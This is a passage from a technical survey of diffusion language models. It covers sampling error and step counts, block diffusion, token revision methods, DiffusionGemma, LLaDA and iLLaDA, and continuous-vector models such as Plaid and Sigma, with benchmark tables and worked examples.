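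The two results are compatible because perplexity is an average over tokens, so broken rules can have very little effect on it. If a model gives all valid texts the right relative probabilities but puts half of its total probability on texts that break a rule, each valid text is half as probable as it should be. Over 1,000 tokens, that one-bit loss raises the perplexity by less than 0.1%. Even if 999 out of every 1,000 generated texts broke a rule, the perplexity would be only 0.7% above the best possible. So a model can be almost perfect by the standard measure of fluency and still almost never write a text without a mistake. The sequence error rate is the closer analogy for a chain of reasoning, where one bad step is enough to spoil the argument.

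*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for text in general. Its bound on the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps and grows with the mutual information between tokens, which is how much knowing each token helps predict the rest. Longer texts usually have more total mutual information, so they need more steps to keep the error of the whole text fixed.

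Feng and colleagues then trained small models on artificial languages, where a program can check every text against the rules. The texts were up to 512 tokens long. With about 64 steps, the masked model matched the perplexity of an autoregressive model of the same size and was 1.57 times as fast. Its sequence error rate fell much more slowly than its perplexity as the number of steps grew. Even with 2,048 steps, the error rate was higher than that of the autoregressive model, which made no errors.

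On ordinary English, the masked model MDLM needed only 32 steps to write 1,024-token texts as fluent as GPT-2's, judged by generative perplexity, the perplexity that a separate language model assigns to the generated text. On GSM8K, a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters wrote answers of about 30 tokens, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens. This test scored only final answers, so it is weaker evidence about whole sequences than the artificial-language tests. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* reports in its published abstract that open diffusion models need so many steps to reach comparable accuracy that they take more computation to run than autoregressive models.

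The theorem about errors describes a worst case, in which a program chooses positions at random in one constructed language. A policy designed around that language's structure could fill one token from each group at every step and finish any text in five steps without error, because the groups are independent. Real text has no such groups, and a policy isn't given the dependencies between tokens. But the example suggests that the errors come from filling dependent tokens together, and that a better policy could avoid some of them.

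### Testing samplers with a perfect denoiser

When a real diffusion model writes a bad text, it is hard to know whether the denoiser or the sampler is at fault. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the denoiser's error by building a language for which they could calculate the right predictions exactly.

Tang and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in a large collection of web text, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They kept the 206 most common successors of each token, plus a tiny chance of jumping to any other. The result is a Markov chain, a language in which each token depends only on the one before it, so a standard algorithm can compute the exact probability of every token at every blank, whichever tokens are visible. They replaced the neural network with these exact probabilities in the samplers of SEDD,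 MDLM, LLaDA and ReMDM, the last of which can hide filled tokens again. Each sampler generated 512 texts of 1,024 tokens for each setting, with between 8 and 1,024 steps. The main measure compared how often tokens followed each other in the generated texts with the true frequencies.

With few steps, all four samplers produced frequencies far from the true ones. Every prediction they received was perfect, so the error came only from predicting tokens in parallel. For three of the samplers, the error disappeared only as the number of steps approached the number of tokens. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' result that the number of steps needed for correctness grows in proportion to length.

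LLaDA's sampler, which uses confidence decoding, did not converge, and its texts became more repetitive and formulaic with more steps. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the sampler's reliance on the denoiser's confidence. A trained network's confidence reflects a great deal about language, but the exact probabilities of a Markov chain reflect only which word tends to follow which, so the sampler kept returning to a few common patterns. The experiment therefore can't show how much LLaDA distorts the distribution when it uses its own network, but it does show that choosing positions by confidence can distort it even when the confidence is exactly right.

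The usual quality scores did not reflect these errors. With few steps, LLaDA's sampler produced texts with high per-token probability under the true language, but their variety and pair frequencies were badly wrong. MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, stayed high for ReMDM at every number of steps.

Generative perplexity was the easiest metric to improve without improving the text. Tang and colleagues took a plain left-to-right generator for the same Markov chain and sharpened its probabilities, making likely tokens even likelier. The accurate generator had a generative perplexity of 688.4, because text in which each word depends only on the previous one reads like nonsense. Strong sharpening lowered the figure to 1.27, which would usually be read as a large improvement, but the texts had lost almost all of their variety. They scored well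 because the next token was nearly always obvious. Confidence decoding and always taking the top token also tend to make text more predictable and less varied, so a diffusion model's low generative perplexity may reflect its decoding settings more than the quality of its text.

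## Blocks, revision and today's large models

The basic sampler has two practical weaknesses. The user has to fix the length of the answer before the model starts writing, and the sampler can't change a token once it is visible. Developers of large models have dealt with the first by having the model write in blocks and with the second by letting it revise visible tokens.

### Writing in blocks

If the program adds 1,024 blanks after the prompt and the answer takes only 100 tokens, every run of the denoiser still processes all 1,024 positions. If the answer needs 1,100 tokens, it is cut off. Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, give these two problems as the reason for block diffusion, which most of the recent large diffusion models use.

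Block diffusion applies the chain rule to blocks of tokens. If B₁ is the first block, B₂ the second and so on, then

P(text) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁, B₂) × …

Each factor is its own small diffusion process. The program adds a block of blanks or random tokens after the finished text, denoises it over several steps, commits the result and starts another block. It stops when a block contains an end-of-text marker. With blocks of one token, this is an autoregressive model, and with a single block as long as the text, it is the basic sampler.

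Each position in the current block can attend to the rest of the block and to all earlier text, but the earlier text can't attend to the current block. The network's internal results for the finished text therefore never change, so the program stores them in a KV cache and each run computes only the current block. LLaDA's network has no such one-way rule, so any new token can change the results for every other position, and reusing old results gives only an approximation.

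A model that generates text in blocks can't plan across the whole text. If a block ended after "empty" in "The kettle was empty so she filled it", the model would have to commit to "empty" before generating "filled", just as an autoregressive model does. Similarly, later blocks can't correct a wrong first line in a long solution.

A diffusion model that writes in blocks can still plan within a block. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from DiffusionGemma, which uses blocks of 256 tokens. The prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, began with −1, then worked through the steps correctly and had to add a correction at the end. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but the answer changed to −15 at the next denoising step and then to −25, which is correct,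 as the working took shape later in the block. If the working had continued into a second block, the answer would have been final before the model finished the calculation.

That is one selected example, and the ability has limits. DiffusionGemma solved none of the test Sudoku puzzles until its developers fine-tuned it on Sudoku, after which it solved 84%. Yet Sudoku seems ideal for a model that can fill a block in any order, because a grid has only 81 cells and each one constrains many others.

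Blocks also waste time at their edges, because a block is finished only when its slowest token is. Mann and colleagues counted how many tokens DiffusionGemma accepted at each step on a set of programming problems. The steps near the start and end of a block made up 40% of the total but produced only 17% of the tokens. Their method, B3, starts the next block before the current one is finished and processes both in the same run of the model. The current block's predictions don't depend on the next block, so they stay the same. The next block starts from a context that may still change, so the method suits only models that can revise their tokens. Across three models and ten benchmarks, B3 raised speed by 11.5–14.5% and changed average accuracy by less than one point.

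### Revising visible tokens

A masked diffusion model's training never includes wrong visible tokens, so the model is not trained to correct them. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary masked model overwrite its own visible tokens during generation. The model failed to fix its errors because its predictions at visible positions carry little information.

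The simplest remedy is remasking, which needs no extra training. The program hides some of the filled tokens again, usually those with the lowest confidence, and the denoiser refills them using more context. Training with random-replacement noise instead teaches the model that a visible token can be wrong. LLaDA 2.1, a 2026 family of models with 16 and 100 billion parameters, combines this noise with masking.

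A learned corrector practises on the model's own mistakes, which look more like real errors than random tokens do. Schiff and colleagues' version, ProSeCo, adds two operations to each training step:

1. Fill every position with the denoiser's top token, which gives a complete draft containing the model's own errors.
2. Run the same network on the draft and train it to predict the original token at every position.

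During generation, the program pauses the unmasking at regular intervals, makes a complete draft, runs the network on it a few times and replaces the tokens that were already visible with the results for those positions.

Schiff and colleagues tested all three remedies on the same model, LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter base version, with the same fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K and MATH, and the percentage of programs that pass their tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks.

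| Training and generation | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 88.9 | 46.6 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary masking, with remasking | 88.5 | 46.2 | 56.1 | 50.0 |
| Masking mixed with random replacement | 89.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| ProSeCo training, no correction steps | 91.4 | 52.0 | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| ProSeCo training, with correction steps | 92.2 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |

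Remasking lowered scores slightly on mathematics and clearly on MBPP. Other remasking settings did better but still scored well below ProSeCo. The learned corrector did best on all four sets, but much of its gain came from the new training, before the model revised anything. On GSM8K, the training added 2.5 points and the correction steps only 0.8. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training on flawed drafts makes the model more robust to errors in its own context. Because ProSeCo runs the network twice per training step, they also trained the ordinary model for twice as many steps, but it still scored below ProSeCo on every set.

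#### When revision misses the error

Remasking by confidence works only if the model is less confident about wrong tokens than about right ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this on computer programs in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025). They swapped one to five tokens in correct programs for others of the same kind (a variable for a variable, a number for a number) and kept the programs that then failed their tests.

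When a program contained one wrong token, that token had the lowest confidence in only 18% of cases for LLaDA and 9% for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. It was among the five lowest in 77% of cases for LLaDA and 59% for Dream. Zhang and colleagues then hid every token with a probability of 0.9 or less, let the model refill them and repeated the process. Dream repaired 78% of the programs after one round but only 73% after four. Further rounds often overwrote correct tokens and left the error in place.

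Training with random replacements helped the models find the errors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with about one visible token in ten replaced, and scored it only on the hidden and replaced tokens. On the HumanEval programs, the model was least confident about the wrong token 61% of the time, up from 17%. Across all four sets of programs, the share repaired in one round rose from 55% to 73%, while the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 60%. After four rounds the advantage had almost disappeared (62% against 61%), mostly because the new model had started inserting a formatting marker that made the scoring script discard its programs.

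In-place revision, however, repaired almost none of the incorrect programs that the models had written themselves, which differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens. It also can't insert or delete tokens, because the length of the text is fixed. The method can therefore fix a small error in an otherwise sound text but not a wrong approach. The nonsense line in the marble solution, "Giving marbles away leaves half of them", is more like a wrong approach, because the error isn't in any single token.

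#### When to revise

Revising early can do harm, because there is little text to judge a token by. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose which blanks to fill, which visible tokens to replace and what to write, in a single run of the network. With their method, PURL, LLaDA got 81.7% of final answers right on GSM8K and 50.3% on MATH-500, compared with 77.4% and 48.4% for the best alternative.

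They tested when to allow revision on a small model that solves GSM8K problems by writing Python programs. The model got 19.0% right with revision switched off and 26.5% when it could revise at any time. Allowing revision only once 60% of the response was visible gave 28.4%, and waiting until 90% was visible gave 30.6%, with fewer than half as many changes. The lines that do the calculating appeared late, so for most of the run the model had nothing to check early tokens against.

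The model also had to learn to leave correct tokens alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that rewards keeping them, accuracy at eight tokens per step fell from 44.1% to 7.5%. At one token per step, the full method scored 55.0%, against 43.8% for the best alternative. It made no revisions in that setting, so the gain must have come from better predictions and a better reveal order. With eight or more tokens per step, the model did revise. In separate tests that kept the network and the way of choosing blanks fixed, switching revision on added 6 to 11 points.

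### DiffusionGemma: converting an autoregressive model

In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced Google's model of that name on 10 June 2026 and said it could generate text up to four times faster. DiffusionGemma combines blocks with revision, and anyone can download its weights. Google DeepMind built it from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive mixture-of-experts model that has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token. The conversion took less than 10% of the training tokens used for Gemma 4.

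The model processes the prompt and the finished blocks from left to right, as Gemma 4 does, and fills the cache. It uses the same weights to denoise the current block of 256 tokens, with attention in both directions.

The developers trained the model in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, it learned to restore blocks corrupted with random-replacement noise. It soon wrote good short answers, but it took much longer to learn to reason at length before answering, and at first it often got stuck in loops. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, with distillation, which trains the model to do in a few steps what had previously taken it many. This stage raised the average score on two hard benchmarks by 10 points, increased the number of tokens per run from 5 to nearly 20, and halved the length of the outputs.

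To generate a block, the sampler works like this:

1. Fill the block with 256 random tokens.
2. Run the network and draw a token for every position from its probabilities.
3. Rank the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain, accept tokens until their entropies add up to about 0.1.
4. Put new random tokens in all the other positions and go back to step 2.
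5. Stop when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the top tokens are the same as at the previous step, or after 48 steps.

The ranking starts over at every step, so the model can revise any token in the current block, even one it has already accepted, until the block is finished. The model takes about 12 steps per block on average.

The entropy budget in step 3 limits the error from filling positions in parallel. This joint dependence error, which comes from treating the positions as independent, can never exceed the sum of their entropies. In the register of twenty pupils with exactly one absent, each entry has an entropy of about 0.2, which is already more than the budget, so the sampler accepts only one entry in its first step.

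This protection depends on the quality of the model's probabilities, and the second training stage deliberately lowers their entropy. The model can also be confident in bad text. After only the first stage, and with a limit of 48 steps, it often began a sound chain of reasoning and then repeated the same few tokens. Repetition is very predictable, so the entropy fell sharply and the stopping rule ended the block early, treating the loop as finished text. The second stage removed most of these loops.

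#### What passes from one step to the next

In LLaDA, only the partly filled text passes from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma passes on both the current 256 tokens and a self-conditioning matrix, which contains one vector for each position. To make each vector, the program averages the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model has just given them, and puts the average through a small network. If the model gives "New" and "Los" equal probability at some position, the vector is a blend of the two. The token in that position may be random noise at the next step, but the vector still carries the model's prediction. The matrix is all zeros at the first step.

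When a block is finished, the network reads its final tokens and adds the result to the cache. The matrix does not carry over, so later blocks depend only on the text. Within a block, part of the model's working state is never written out as words, so someone reading the text may not be able to follow all of the model's reasoning.

#### Speed and quality against Gemma 4

A run of DiffusionGemma handles 256 positions where a run of Gemma 4 handles one, yet on the graphics chip it takes only 3.2 times as long. When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time moving the model's weights out of memory, and that cost is similar for one token and for many. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, a run takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 tokens on average:

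19.74 / 0.01356 s ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with a small helper model that drafts tokens ahead. The diffusion model's advantage shrinks when many people share the chip, and from about 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total. Speed also depends on the software. Using a public implementation, Mann and colleagues measured a similar number of tokens per run but only 119 tokens per second.

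The faster generation is less accurate. DiffusionGemma can still generate text from left to right with the same weights, which allows a three-way comparison. All three columns show results for models that reason at length before they answer.

| | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
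| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Average tokens written | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

These scores measure correct answers and programs that pass their tests, not whether the reasoning steps are valid. The three score about the same on school problems. On competition mathematics, DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below its parent, but it recovers 15 of those points when the same weights write from left to right. The network therefore still has the knowledge needed for many of these problems, but fails to use it when generating by diffusion. This may be partly because the model writes less when it generates by diffusion. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also attributes the gap to the short first stage, the choice to optimise for speed and a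 design inherited from an autoregressive model.

### LLaDA and iLLaDA: training from scratch

A model trained from scratch avoids that inheritance but needs far more computation. LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, is about the same size and uses the same loss, but it was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of similar size, and with Dream, which other researchers converted from Qwen2.5. Base models have only been pre-trained, while instruct models have also been trained to follow requests.

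| | iLLaDA 8B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 12 | 2.3 | 18 + 0.6 | 18 |
| Base, GSM8K | 81.9 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Base, MATH | 38.4 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| Base, average of 8 benchmarks | 63.9 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 89.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 91.6 |
| Instruct, MATH | 56.7 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 75.5 |
| Instruct, HumanEval | 65.9 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 84.8 |
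| Instruct, average of 7 benchmarks | 67.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |

The iLLaDA base model matches Qwen2.5 after training on a third less text, which is good evidence that masked diffusion can learn as much as left-to-right training at this size. The instruct model is 10 points behind on average and 19 behind on MATH. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they acknowledge that the comparison with autoregressive models isn't fully matched. iLLaDA is trained without blocks and its attention runs in both directions, but it generates text block by block so that an answer can be any length.

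### Speed and accuracy in late 2026

For a single user, diffusion models are now much faster than comparable autoregressive ones. DiffusionGemma is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 running with its helper model. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, delivers about 600 tokens per second through its public interface.

On reasoning, easy benchmarks no longer separate the two kinds of model. Mann and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and the two LLaDA 2.1 models under the same conditions and counted correct final answers:

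| | DiffusionGemma 26B | LLaDA 2.1, 100B | LLaDA 2.1, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 46.7 |

AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the larger LLaDA 2.1 model 45.0% on GSM8K, less than half of what Mann and colleagues measured, which suggests a fault in the report's test.

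On harder problems, the open diffusion models are still behind. DiffusionGemma trails Gemma 4 by 8 to 19 points on the four harder benchmarks in the comparison above. Mercury 2 does better. At its highest setting it scored 91.7% on AIME 2026 and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, slightly ahead of Gemma 4 on both, but it was 7 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 16 behind on BigBench Extra Hard. Inception Labs has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed a larger network than an autoregressive model would to reach these scores.

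## Diffusion over continuous vectors

Continuous diffusion models add noise to vectors that represent the tokens, much as image generators add it to pixels. Dieleman recalls that this similarity appealed to researchers in 2022 because they hoped to reuse the sampling and speed-up techniques being developed for images. Text adds two problems: finding suitable vectors for the tokens and turning the finished vectors back into tokens.

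### From tokens to vectors and back

An embedding table lists one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Plaid, a 2023 model, and its successors use vectors of 16 numbers with a length of one. Write e for a token's clean vector and ε for Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve. At noise level t, the network receives

z = α_t × e + σ_t × ε,  with α_t² + σ_t² = 1

As t goes from 0 to 1, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the noise drowns out the token.

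Suppose each vector has two numbers, with "boil" at (1, 0) and "heat" at (0.8, 0.6). In "Kettles boil water", let α be 0.6, σ be 0.8, and the noise for "boil" be (0.5, −0.25). The network then receives (1.0, −0.2) at that position, along with the noisy vectors for the other two words. It outputs a probability for every token at every position. If it gives "boil" and "heat" 0.5 each at the second position, the program averages their vectors and gets (0.9, 0.3) as its estimate of the clean vector.

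To generate text, the program starts from pure noise. At each step it splits the current vector into the estimated clean part and the noise that remains, then recombines them with less noise. Here the remaining noise is

((1.0, −0.2) − 0.6 × (0.9, 0.3)) / 0.8 = (0.575, −0.475)

At the next level, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the new vector is 0.8 × (0.9, 0.3) + 0.6 × (0.575, −0.475) = (1.065, −0.045). Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step. After the last step, the program runs the network once more and takes the most probable token at each position.

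No token is final until the readout at the end. A masked model that fills both blanks of "She was born in ____ ____" at once can write "New Angeles". A continuous model can shift both positions slightly towards New York at one step, and its next estimates depend on both shifts. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), who introduced Plaid in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, note that a perfect network taking ever smaller steps would reproduce the true distribution of texts. With few steps, errors like "New Angeles" can return, because the final readout picks each token separately.

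### The step back to tokens

The average (0.9, 0.3) is not the vector of any word. If a run ends on a point like this, it is unclear which token the point represents. The first version of Diffusion-LM (Li et al., 2022) often ended on vectors that did not correspond to a single word. To fix this, Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the clean vector at every noise level, instead of the slightly less noisy vector of the next step. During generation, they also replaced each estimate with the nearest word vector, which they called the clamping trick.

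Plaid uses the network itself to convert the final vectors to tokens, so the surrounding text can help resolve an ambiguous vector. Even so, sceptics doubt that Gaussian noise suits language. *Diffusion Language Models: An Experimental Analysis* (June 2026) gives three reasons: the path from noise to text can pass through regions that match no token, converting vectors to tokens adds errors, and a small shift in a vector can greatly change the meaning. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) confirms that continuous models can still produce vectors that represent no word.

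### Learning the vectors

The embedding table affects the order in which a text takes shape. Tokens with distant vectors become distinguishable early, while the noise is still strong, and tokens with similar vectors only near the end. In the example, the model could rule out "seven" long before it chose between "boil" and "heat".

The obvious training loss is the squared distance between the estimated vector and the true one. But if the table is trained with the network on this loss alone, there is a degenerate solution: make every vector zero and always predict zero. The loss is then perfect and all words are identical. Earlier developers chose the vectors by hand or added constraints. Plaid's loss is instead a bound on the likelihood of the text itself:

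−log p(text) ≤ E[ weight(t) × |estimate − e|² ] + E[ −log P(text | almost clean vectors) ] + a term for the fully noisy end

The second term measures the network's error in recovering the tokens from their vectors, and it becomes large if the vectors coincide. Gulrajani and Hashimoto removed Plaid's components one at a time, and removing the learned table had the largest effect, raising the bound on the loss per token from 3.89 to 4.54.

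*On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for ELF, whose developers tried learned vectors and found that those of a pretrained text encoder worked much better. ELF does not train on a likelihood bound, which may explain the difference.

### Vectors for a whole passage

In an embedding-space model such as Diffusion-LM or Plaid, each vector stands for one token. Latent diffusion works on the output of an encoder that processes the whole passage, so each vector can carry information about many tokens, and there may be far fewer vectors than tokens. *Cosmos* (2025) describes an early system, PLANNER, in which an encoder turns a passage into 16 vectors, a diffusion model learns to generate such sets of 16, and an autoregressive model, GPT-2, generates the text from them.

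This approach has different weaknesses. GPT-2 can write fluent text by itself, so it is hard to tell how much the diffusion model contributes, as *Cosmos* points out. In tests of *DiLaDiff* (2026), more latent capacity made the original text easier to recover but did not necessarily improve generated text, because a larger latent space can be harder for the diffusion model to learn. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) addresses this by training the encoder together with the diffusion model. It also adds noise to the decoder's input during training so that the decoder learns to handle imperfect vectors. Long passages remain difficult, according to *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026).

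### The cost of training

Gulrajani and Hashimoto trained Plaid and autoregressive models of many sizes with a range of computing budgets. Both improved at a similar rate as the budget grew, but Plaid needed 64 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Their largest Plaid model, with a billion parameters, assigned higher likelihoods to standard test texts than the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million.

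In May 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*. They rebuilt Plaid as RePlaid, with the same network design as a masked model, and trained all the models on the same data. RePlaid needed 20 times the training computation of an autoregressive model, and the masked model needed 14 times. Much of the original gap was therefore not inherent to continuous diffusion.

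### Sigma

Nvidia's Sigma, released in October 2026 in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters, is the largest test so far of a likelihood-trained continuous model. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training, which started from finished autoregressive models and continued for a further 300 billion tokens. The training loss combined left-to-right prediction with a Plaid-style bound on blocks of 32 tokens, and Sigma generates text block by block.

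The vectors partially collapsed despite the likelihood bound. Five of the sixteen directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation between tokens, so many tokens were close together and a small error could turn one into another. Yang and colleagues added a loss that spreads the vectors evenly in all directions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on six mathematics and programming benchmarks from 68.0% to 71.9% with 256 denoising steps per block, and from 46.1% to 61.5% with only eight steps, where the errors are larger.

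The table compares Sigma with Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a masked model that has the same basic architecture and can also write from left to right, and with Qwen3, an autoregressive model. All have about 8 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct final answers or of programs that pass their tests.

| | Sigma | Nemotron, masked diffusion | Nemotron, left to right | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
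| Base, GSM8K | 88.6 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Base, HumanEval | 65.1 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| Base, MBPP | 65.7 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 92.0 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| Instruct, HumanEval | 82.5 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| Instruct, MBPP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 81.9 |
| Instruct, average of 10 benchmarks | 59.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 62.8 |

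Sigma is level with the masked model on school mathematics and programming, which is strong evidence that Gaussian noise can work for language. On MATH-500, which is harder, Yang and colleagues report results in which the masked model is ahead by 6 points at 8 billion parameters and by about 2 at 3 billion, although they write in their abstract that Sigma beats its rivals on this benchmark after fine-tuning.

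These scores also took 257 runs of the network for every 32 tokens, or about eight per token, while an autoregressive model needs one per token. A version trained to imitate Sigma's output in eight runs per block kept almost all of the base model's accuracy on GSM8K (87.9%) but fell to 58.2% on MBPP, where a single wrong token can break a program.

### Guidance and score temperature

Sigma depends heavily on two ways of steering generation. Classifier-free guidance uses two estimates of the clean vectors, one made with the prompt and earlier blocks visible and one made without them. The program starts from the second and moves past the first:

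guided estimate = e_without + w × (e_with − e_without)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate. If e_with is (0.9, 0.3), e_without is (0.2, 0.1) and w is 3, the guided estimate is (2.3, 0.7), which is in the same direction from e_without as e_with is, but three times as far away.

Score temperature, which comes from *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022), needs no second estimate. The crudest guess at the clean vector is z/α, which simply ignores the noise. Score temperature τ moves the estimate away from that guess:

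sharpened estimate = z/α + (1/τ) × (e_with − z/α)

Sigma's main results use w = 3 and τ = 0.1, so the second formula multiplies the network's correction by ten.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a 3-billion-parameter base model trained without the loss that spreads the vectors. With neither form of steering, the model got 52.4% of GSM8K answers right and solved 13.2% of HumanEval tasks. With guidance alone, at the best setting for each benchmark, it reached 82.4% and 47.0%. Sharpening the network's token probabilities, so that likely tokens became likelier, gave 79.1% on GSM8K, so the comparison with the context-free estimate was not essential there.

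Taken to its limit, sharpening uses only the top token's vector at each step, much like Diffusion-LM's clamping trick. In another test, at τ = 0.3, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.2% to 71.8% without guidance but lowered it from 83.2% to 76.8% with strong guidance.

### Probability as a region of vectors

A masked model gives probabilities to tokens. A continuous model defines a density over vectors, which is a probability per unit of volume. A whole region of vectors leads to each text, and the probability of the text is the total over that region:

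P(text) = ∫ p(z) × P(text | z) dz

Here z stands for all the vectors of the text together. The most probable text may not have the highest density. Suppose z is one-dimensional, and text A has a density of 20 over a region 0.01 wide while text B has a density of 0.4 over a region 2 wide. Their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so B is four times as probable although its density is one-fiftieth of A's. In latent diffusion the regions overlap, because the decoder can produce several different texts from the same vectors.

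The integral is too hard to compute, so Yang and colleagues use the likelihood bound instead. They checked how often the correct answer had the best score on six multiple-choice tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model without the spreading loss, ranking by the diffusion bound picked the right answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for ranking by the same network's left-to-right likelihood. These tests directly measure whether the more probable text is the correct one, but only for short answers without reasoning steps.

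Steering changes the distribution that the model samples from. Write c for the context. At each noise level, the two formulas together follow the density

(p(z | c)^w × p(z)^(1−w))^(1/τ)

instead of p(z | c). This concentrates the samples on a smaller set of texts. A single attempt is then more likely to be right, but repeated attempts resemble one another more. Yang and colleagues measured this on MBPP with a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one attempt, the best score temperature was 0.1. As k grew to 256, the best value rose to 0.4, then 0.7 and finally 1.0, which means no sharpening at all.

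The large gains from steering suggest that a model's more probable answers are correct more often than its randomly sampled ones. But they don't show that steering improves the model's reasoning. If each token of a 100-token solution has an independent 1% chance of being a slip, about 63% of solutions contain at least one. Sharpening can remove these slips without improving the method of solution.

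Guidance also strengthens the influence of the preceding text whether or not that text is correct. Ignoring τ, the guided density is proportional to p(z) × p(c | z)^w by Bayes' rule, so it favours blocks that fit the preceding text especially closely. That text includes the model's own earlier steps, so if the model has mistakenly written "Giving marbles away leaves half of them", guidance makes "18 ÷ 2 = 9" more likely as the next line.

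## Which probability distribution the model defines

An autoregressive model defines one probability distribution over texts, the product of its next-token probabilities. A masked diffusion model defines a different distribution for each unmasking policy. The most probable text can therefore change with the policy, even though the network stays the same.

### The ideal case

An autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model would define the same distribution if both learned perfectly from the same data. The autoregressive model would give the true probability of each token given the tokens to its left, and the diffusion model's denoiser would give the true probability of each token given any set of visible tokens. Because the chain rule works in any order, both would assign every text its true probability. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) states that, for the masked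 model with a perfect denoiser, filling one position at a time is exact in any order.

Take a language whose texts have only two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1. In the training data, x₁ is 1 half the time. When x₁ is 1, x₂ is 1 with probability 0.9, and when x₁ is 0, x₂ is 1 with probability 0.2. From left to right, the text 11 has a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

To go from right to left, we first need the overall frequency of x₂ = 1, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Among the texts where x₂ = 1, the fraction with x₁ = 1 is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.818. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.818 gives 0.45 again.

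Differences between real models must therefore come from imperfect learning, network design or sampling. *Unified Energy for Invariant and Independent Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between a diffusion model and the true distribution into three parts. The first is the network's limited capacity. The second is dependence between tokens filled in the same step, which can produce "cat sits on the bone" from a mixture of a cat sentence and a dog sentence. The third is committing to a token too early, such as choosing "cat" where "car" would have fit the later context. With a perfect denoiser and one token per step, early commitment would do no harm, because the model would choose "cat" with the correct probability and then fill in text that fits it.

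### When the predictions disagree

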